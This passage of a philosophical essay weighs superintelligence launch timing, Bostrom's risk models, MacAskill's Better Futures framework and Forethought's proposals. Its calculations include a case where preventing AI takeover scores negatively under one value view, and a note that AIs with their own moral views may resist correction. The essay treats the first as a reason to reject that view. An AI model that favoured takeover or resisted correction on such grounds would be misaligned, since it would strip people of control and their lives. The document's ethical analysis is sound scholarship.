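Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left to live. If the launch succeeds, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old, which is about 0.07% a year and implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

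(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

So the risk *x* has to be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At a risk of 97%, people have a 3% chance of living another 1,400 years, which gives an average of 42 years, slightly more than 40. At 98%, the average is only 28 years.

The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on the assumptions. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good as it is now, the limit would be 67%. If people care 3% less about each year than about the year before it, the 40 years count as about 18 and the 1,400 as about 33, so the limit falls from 97% to about 44%.

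Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make AI safer. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, people now alive do best by waiting 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Waiting another year would then reduce the risk by roughly two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die during that year, and most of them would have survived a launch.

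Bostrom says no particular policy follows from these models. Nobody controls the date of a launch, and a badly designed pause might drive AI development into secret or military programmes. Still, he suggests moving quickly towards human-level AI and being prepared to slow down shortly before deploying it widely.

### What happens when more than existing people counts

Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, so he does not take the impartial perspective. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens and digital minds with moral status. In a note to the version he posted online, he says he had planned to analyse the timing with future generations included, but that this work "might never get done". Even that analysis might not have covered beauty or knowledge that benefits nobody.

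Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the restriction to existing people a kind of "deniability clause". He thinks it lets Bostrom publish reckless conclusions and then say that they are only what one perspective implies. He also objects that the models include how long and how well people live, but mostly leave out what they want. He expects that most people wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent, and thinks nobody should build superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees.

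The complaint about deniability is only partly fair, since Bostrom announces the restriction in his subtitle. But his advice to "move quickly" is still based on models that omit the future generations he used to emphasise. The objection about preferences is more serious because it applies even on a person-affecting view. If people's wish for humanity to continue counts towards their welfare, as desire theorists think, extinction deprives them of more than their remaining years. Haggstrom is only guessing about the 1%, though, and people's answers would probably depend a good deal on how the question was worded.

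A reader who discussed the paper online raised a different problem. The model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, with the survivors living for another 1,400 years. Anyone who cares even slightly about what happens after us should prefer the certain deaths, because the survivors could have children and carry on our civilisation. Yet most people would find it monstrous to accept those deaths in exchange for the survivors' longer lives, so the reader concludes that they should also reject the 97% risk of killing everyone.

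A defender of the model might say that killing people by lottery is worse than allowing a technology to go ahead, or that it is unfair for a few to live so long while everyone else dies. These are good reasons to reject the lottery, but humanity's future would still be lost if the gamble failed.

Suppose that everything future generations would do is worth *L* extra years of life for each person now alive, whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. If a failed launch kills everyone, the AIs might still build a civilisation worth *M* such years. Launching is then an improvement if *x*, the probability of such a failure, is below 1,360/(1,400 + L − M).

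| Value of humanity's later history (L) | Limit if the AIs' civilisation is worthless | Limit if it is worth half as much as ours | Limit if it is worth as much as ours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 1,320 years | 50% | 66% | 97% |
| 12,200 years | 10% | 18% | 97% |
| 134,600 years | 1% | 2% | 97% |

The second row shows that a little concern for posterity is enough to change the answer. Even someone who values all of humanity's later history less than one very long life for each person now alive should refuse a risk above 50% if the AIs would leave nothing of value.

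The last column applies to someone who cares about later history only for its excellence and expects the AIs to achieve as much as we would. Impersonal value gives her no reason to accept less risk than Bostrom's model allows. The first column of limits applies to someone who agrees with Frick that humanity itself has final value and thinks AIs would not continue humanity. Although both people believe in impersonal value, at an *L* of 12,200 years the first accepts a risk of 97% and the second accepts no more than 10%.

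### Surviving and flourishing

Bostrom's model treats every successful launch as equally good, apart from how long and how well people now alive would live. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, is more interested in the differences between futures in which nothing goes obviously wrong. He estimates the value of the future by multiplying two quantities:

expected value = S × F

Here S, for Surviving, is the probability that we avoid a catastrophe this century that would make the future nearly worthless. F, for Flourishing, is how good we should expect the future to be if we avoid one, as a fraction of the best future we could realistically achieve.

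Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%, which is close to MacAskill's own view. The future is then worth 8% of the best one. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise S to 100% and the total to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would instead raise the total to 80%, a gain of 72 points. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk entirely. These figures leave out how hard each improvement would be, and MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his approach is that people may not be able to do much to raise F.

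Welfarists can use the model too, because F measures whatever makes a future good. People who believe in impersonal value also include knowledge, beauty or variety in F. MacAskill also says that the approach doesn't require objective facts about value, since someone who denies them can ask which future she would prefer after ideal reflection. An expressivist who hates the idea of a uniform galaxy can therefore let that attitude affect F.

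The four futures show how much difference this makes. We score them with the formula V = W + kE, treat the best of the four as the best achievable future, and give each value below as a percentage of that best.

| Future | Only welfare counts (k = 0) | Excellence counts everywhere (k = 5) | Excellence counts only where someone is conscious (k = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10% | 38% | 38% |
| Successor | 60% | 100% | 100% |
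| Uniform | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Empty | 0% | 43% | 0% |

Impersonal value affects S as well as F. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) treats a future as nearly worthless if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. The empty future is nearly worthless if only welfare counts, but if excellence counts everywhere, it is worth 43% of the best future and more than the human one. Reaching it would then count as *surviving*, even though every human is dead and the machines feel nothing. Two people could therefore agree on the probability of every possible future and still disagree about our chance of survival.

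These percentages don't measure how bleak a future is. One contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against thinking of a future as barren or hollow just because it has a tiny fraction of the best possible value.

### Two projects

Suppose a foundation can fund one of two projects. The first makes AI takeover less likely, moving one percentage point of probability from the empty future to the human one. The second helps prevent an early decision to fill space with copies of a single mind, moving one percentage point from the uniform future to the successor one. Each project raises expected value by 0.01 times the difference in value between its two futures. If only welfare counts, for example, the first project is worth 0.01 × (100 − 0), or 1 point.

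| How excellence counts | From empty to human | From uniform to successor |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (k = 0) | +1 | −4 |
| Everywhere (k = 5) | −0.5 | +0.45 |
| Only where someone is conscious (k = 5) | +4 | +0.45 |

If only welfare counts, the foundation should prevent the takeover and avoid the variety project even if it costs nothing. If excellence counts everywhere, the foundation should do the opposite in both cases. Preventing the takeover would then do harm, because it would replace very accomplished machines with less accomplished people. Most people would take that as a reason to reject counting excellence everywhere rather than to stop worrying about AI takeover.

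When excellence counts everywhere, the foundation can't approve both projects at any value of k. Preventing the takeover is worthwhile only if k is below about 3.3, and protecting variety only if k is above about 4.5. Between those values, the foundation should reject both. At a k of 4, for example, preventing the takeover is worth −0.2 and protecting variety is worth −0.44.

If excellence counts only where someone is conscious, both projects do good. At a k of 5, preventing the takeover is worth almost nine times as much as protecting variety per percentage point of probability, and protecting variety overtakes it only when k is above about 17. But the foundation should still fund the variety project if the same money would shift ten times as much probability there as in the takeover project. A cap on excellence can also make both projects worthwhile. With the cap from the earlier discussion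 of weighing excellence against welfare, they are worth about 0.1 and 0.4.

The surprising −0.5 depends on the stipulated scores. If the machines made titanium cubes and scored 0 for excellence, preventing the takeover would be worth +4 even if excellence counted everywhere. The scores also leave out the special claims of people alive today. On a person-affecting view, preventing the takeover is valuable because it could save them, but the variety project does nothing for them, since neither of its futures includes them.

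### Extinction risk and research on AI consciousness

Real priorities are less tidy than the two projects, but the same differences affect them.

| Practical choice | What welfare alone recommends | What impersonal value does to the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing extinction risk | Strongly in favour, for the sake of people now alive | Usually strengthens it, but can reverse it for AI takeover if unconscious excellence counts |
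| Research on AI consciousness | In favour, since it shows whose welfare is at stake | Strengthens it if excellence requires consciousness, and otherwise can weaken it |
| Keeping options open | In favour where delay costs few lives | Strengthens it |
| Protecting variety from early lock-in | In favour for now, but perhaps not for ever | Leaves it alone for now, and may change it later |
| Leaving parts of space wild | Against, unless someone benefits | Changes it if unseen beauty counts |

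The case for reducing extinction risk depends little on impersonal value, because people have a strong interest in staying alive. Using figures from the American government, Forethought estimates that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point risk of a catastrophe that killed all of them. Governments spend far less than that, so people's interest in survival could justify much more spending on safety without any appeal to the value of art or knowledge.

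Impersonal value matters more when people's own interests favour taking a risk, as they do in Bostrom's model. It also makes the cause of extinction important. If a pandemic kills everyone, our art and science stop, which is a further reason to prevent it. Forethought thinks another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation on Earth, so the loss of excellence might not be permanent. AIs that killed us and then spread through space could prevent that civilisation from arising and displace aliens. If those AIs felt nothing, the universe might lose other conscious admirers as well as us.

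Preventing a catastrophe may also do less for the distant future than it seems to. In an example from Forethought, the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19% of the best possible. A badly run one has a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. The average value of the two futures is 10%. But if we learn that a project has averted a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, and the future we have saved is worth 1.9% on average. This makes work on extinction risk less valuable for anyone who judges it by the far future, but not for someone who does it to save people now alive.

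Research on AI consciousness can be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on how excellence counts. Suppose we have to choose between keeping the human future and handing over to AIs that would build a magnificent civilisation. The AIs are equally likely to be conscious (the successor future) or unconscious (the empty future). A perfect test for consciousness would let us hand over only to conscious AIs. If only welfare counts, the test raises the average value of our choice from 300 to 350. With k at 5, the test raises the average from 525 to 725 if excellence counts only where someone is conscious; if excellence counts everywhere, the average is 750 with or without the test, because even the empty future is worth more than the human one and we would hand over either way.

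No such test exists, and someone who doesn't think excellence requires consciousness still needs to know whether the machines would suffer. There is also a more immediate reason for the research, which matters even to people who don't care about excellence. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) expects almost all future beings to be digital, and encourages AI companies to hire people to work on AI welfare. It also calls for early discussion of whether AIs should have economic and political rights, since most discussion so far has been about consciousness and welfare. If AIs could vote, they might soon outnumber us and decide the course of society, but if they had no rights, companies might own and exploit conscious beings.

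### Keeping options open

Making major decisions temporary is one way to avoid an irreversible mistake. Forethought suggests that new laws and institutions should expire after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless people renew them. If the world is changing very fast, they could instead expire after AIs have done a certain amount of computation. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, is a precedent. Its members began with interim agreements, started to negotiate permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary start made it easier to persuade countries other than the United States to join.

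Welfarists have good reasons to keep many possible futures open, because they disagree about what makes a life go well. Impersonal value adds further reasons, since nobody knows what kinds of art and knowledge new minds might produce, and some of what already exists would be irreplaceable. MacAskill uses the term "viatopia" for a society that can guide itself towards a nearly best future without knowing in advance what that future looks like. He thinks such a society would probably have very little existential risk, leave many possible futures open and let different moral views flourish. Someone who values wild planets and someone who values hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible) could both support such a society for now.

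Some ways of keeping options open are much worse for people now alive than others. Delaying a decision about who owns distant galaxies would hardly affect them. Forethought also proposes slowing down the "intelligence explosion", in which AIs rapidly improve AI, for example by keeping humans involved in important decisions. A slowdown could delay cures for ageing and disease, though, and Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day. The delay may still be good for people now alive if it makes launching advanced AI much safer. If it isn't good for them, supporters would be asking people to die earlier for the sake of future excellence, and on Scanlon's view those people could reasonably refuse.

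*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that nobody knows what the world will look like after AI reaches human level, so early action could easily backfire. A space treaty we signed today might be worse than one we would later write with the help of superintelligent advisers. This is a good objection to a permanent treaty, but a treaty that expires after 20 years would leave us free to write a better one with their help.

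### Variety and early lock-in

Early lock-in happens if a small group, or a single AI system, settles how the future will go before people have had time to think. Forethought worries mainly about dictatorship and suggests, for example, that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and require AI systems to refuse to help with coups. Anyone who doesn't want to live under a dictator can support these measures, whether or not they care about beauty, so counting impersonal value doesn't change the verdict on them.

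AI companies might also cause a less obvious kind of lock-in. Forethought expects them to want models whose moral judgements are predictable and uncontroversial. If such models advised almost everyone, present tastes could last much longer than they should, and an artist as original as Van Gogh might never find an audience. Forethought would prefer AIs that are uncertain about morality and try to find out what is good. It admits that this can conflict with keeping AIs willing to accept correction. An AI with its own ideas about what is good may be harder to control, so the preference for original AIs has to be weighed against everyone's safety.

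Welfarists and people who value variety for its own sake might not disagree until much later. A hedonist who isn't certain of her theory has reason to let other ways of life continue, since one of them might show her that she was wrong. But suppose that after centuries of careful thought everyone agrees that identical contented minds would produce the most welfare. She would then want the uniform future, while someone who thinks variety is good in itself would still want to keep other ways of life. In the two-project example, this is the difference between −4 and +0.45.

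People who value variety might want to prevent that outcome now by guaranteeing variety permanently, but this would itself be an early lock-in and might oblige later generations to preserve ways of life that nobody wanted. A guarantee that had to be renewed periodically would avoid this, although it couldn't stop people from eventually choosing uniformity.

### How much of space to leave alone

Impersonal value could make the greatest practical difference to the use of space. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and nearly all other resources lie beyond the solar system. Forethought fears that whoever arrives first will keep them. It suggests that new laws require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system, unless the purpose is purely scientific. Another idea is to have rules that take effect only once the space economy reaches 1% of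 the size of the Earth's.

People can support these rules without believing in impersonal value, because the rules would help to stop one country or company from becoming more powerful than all the others. They would also give people time to consider which planets to keep. But if only welfare counts, it is hard to justify leaving a lifeless planet untouched when it could support billions of happy minds. MacAskill's series notes that some environmentalists and some people who focus on preventing suffering might want most of the reachable universe to remain a nature reserve forever. The latter needn't find the planets beautiful, since a planet with nobody on it contains no suffering.

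A small reserve would sacrifice relatively little welfare. Suppose that welfare in the uniform future is proportional to the resources it uses. Keeping 1% of space wild would then reduce welfare from 1,000 points to 990. If k is 5, the reserve would be worthwhile if its beauty added more than 2 points to E. Keeping half of space wild would reduce welfare by 500 points, so its beauty would have to add more than 100 points to E, which is more than any of the four futures scores for excellence. People who count natural beauty might therefore support reserves around Saturn and a few exceptional nebulae, but still allow others to use most of the galaxies.

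This calculation assumes that unseen beauty counts. If beauty matters only when somebody appreciates it, the reserve has to be somewhere people or AIs will visit, or at least study through a telescope. This view would still justify protecting Saturn's rings, but not a planet that nobody will look at.
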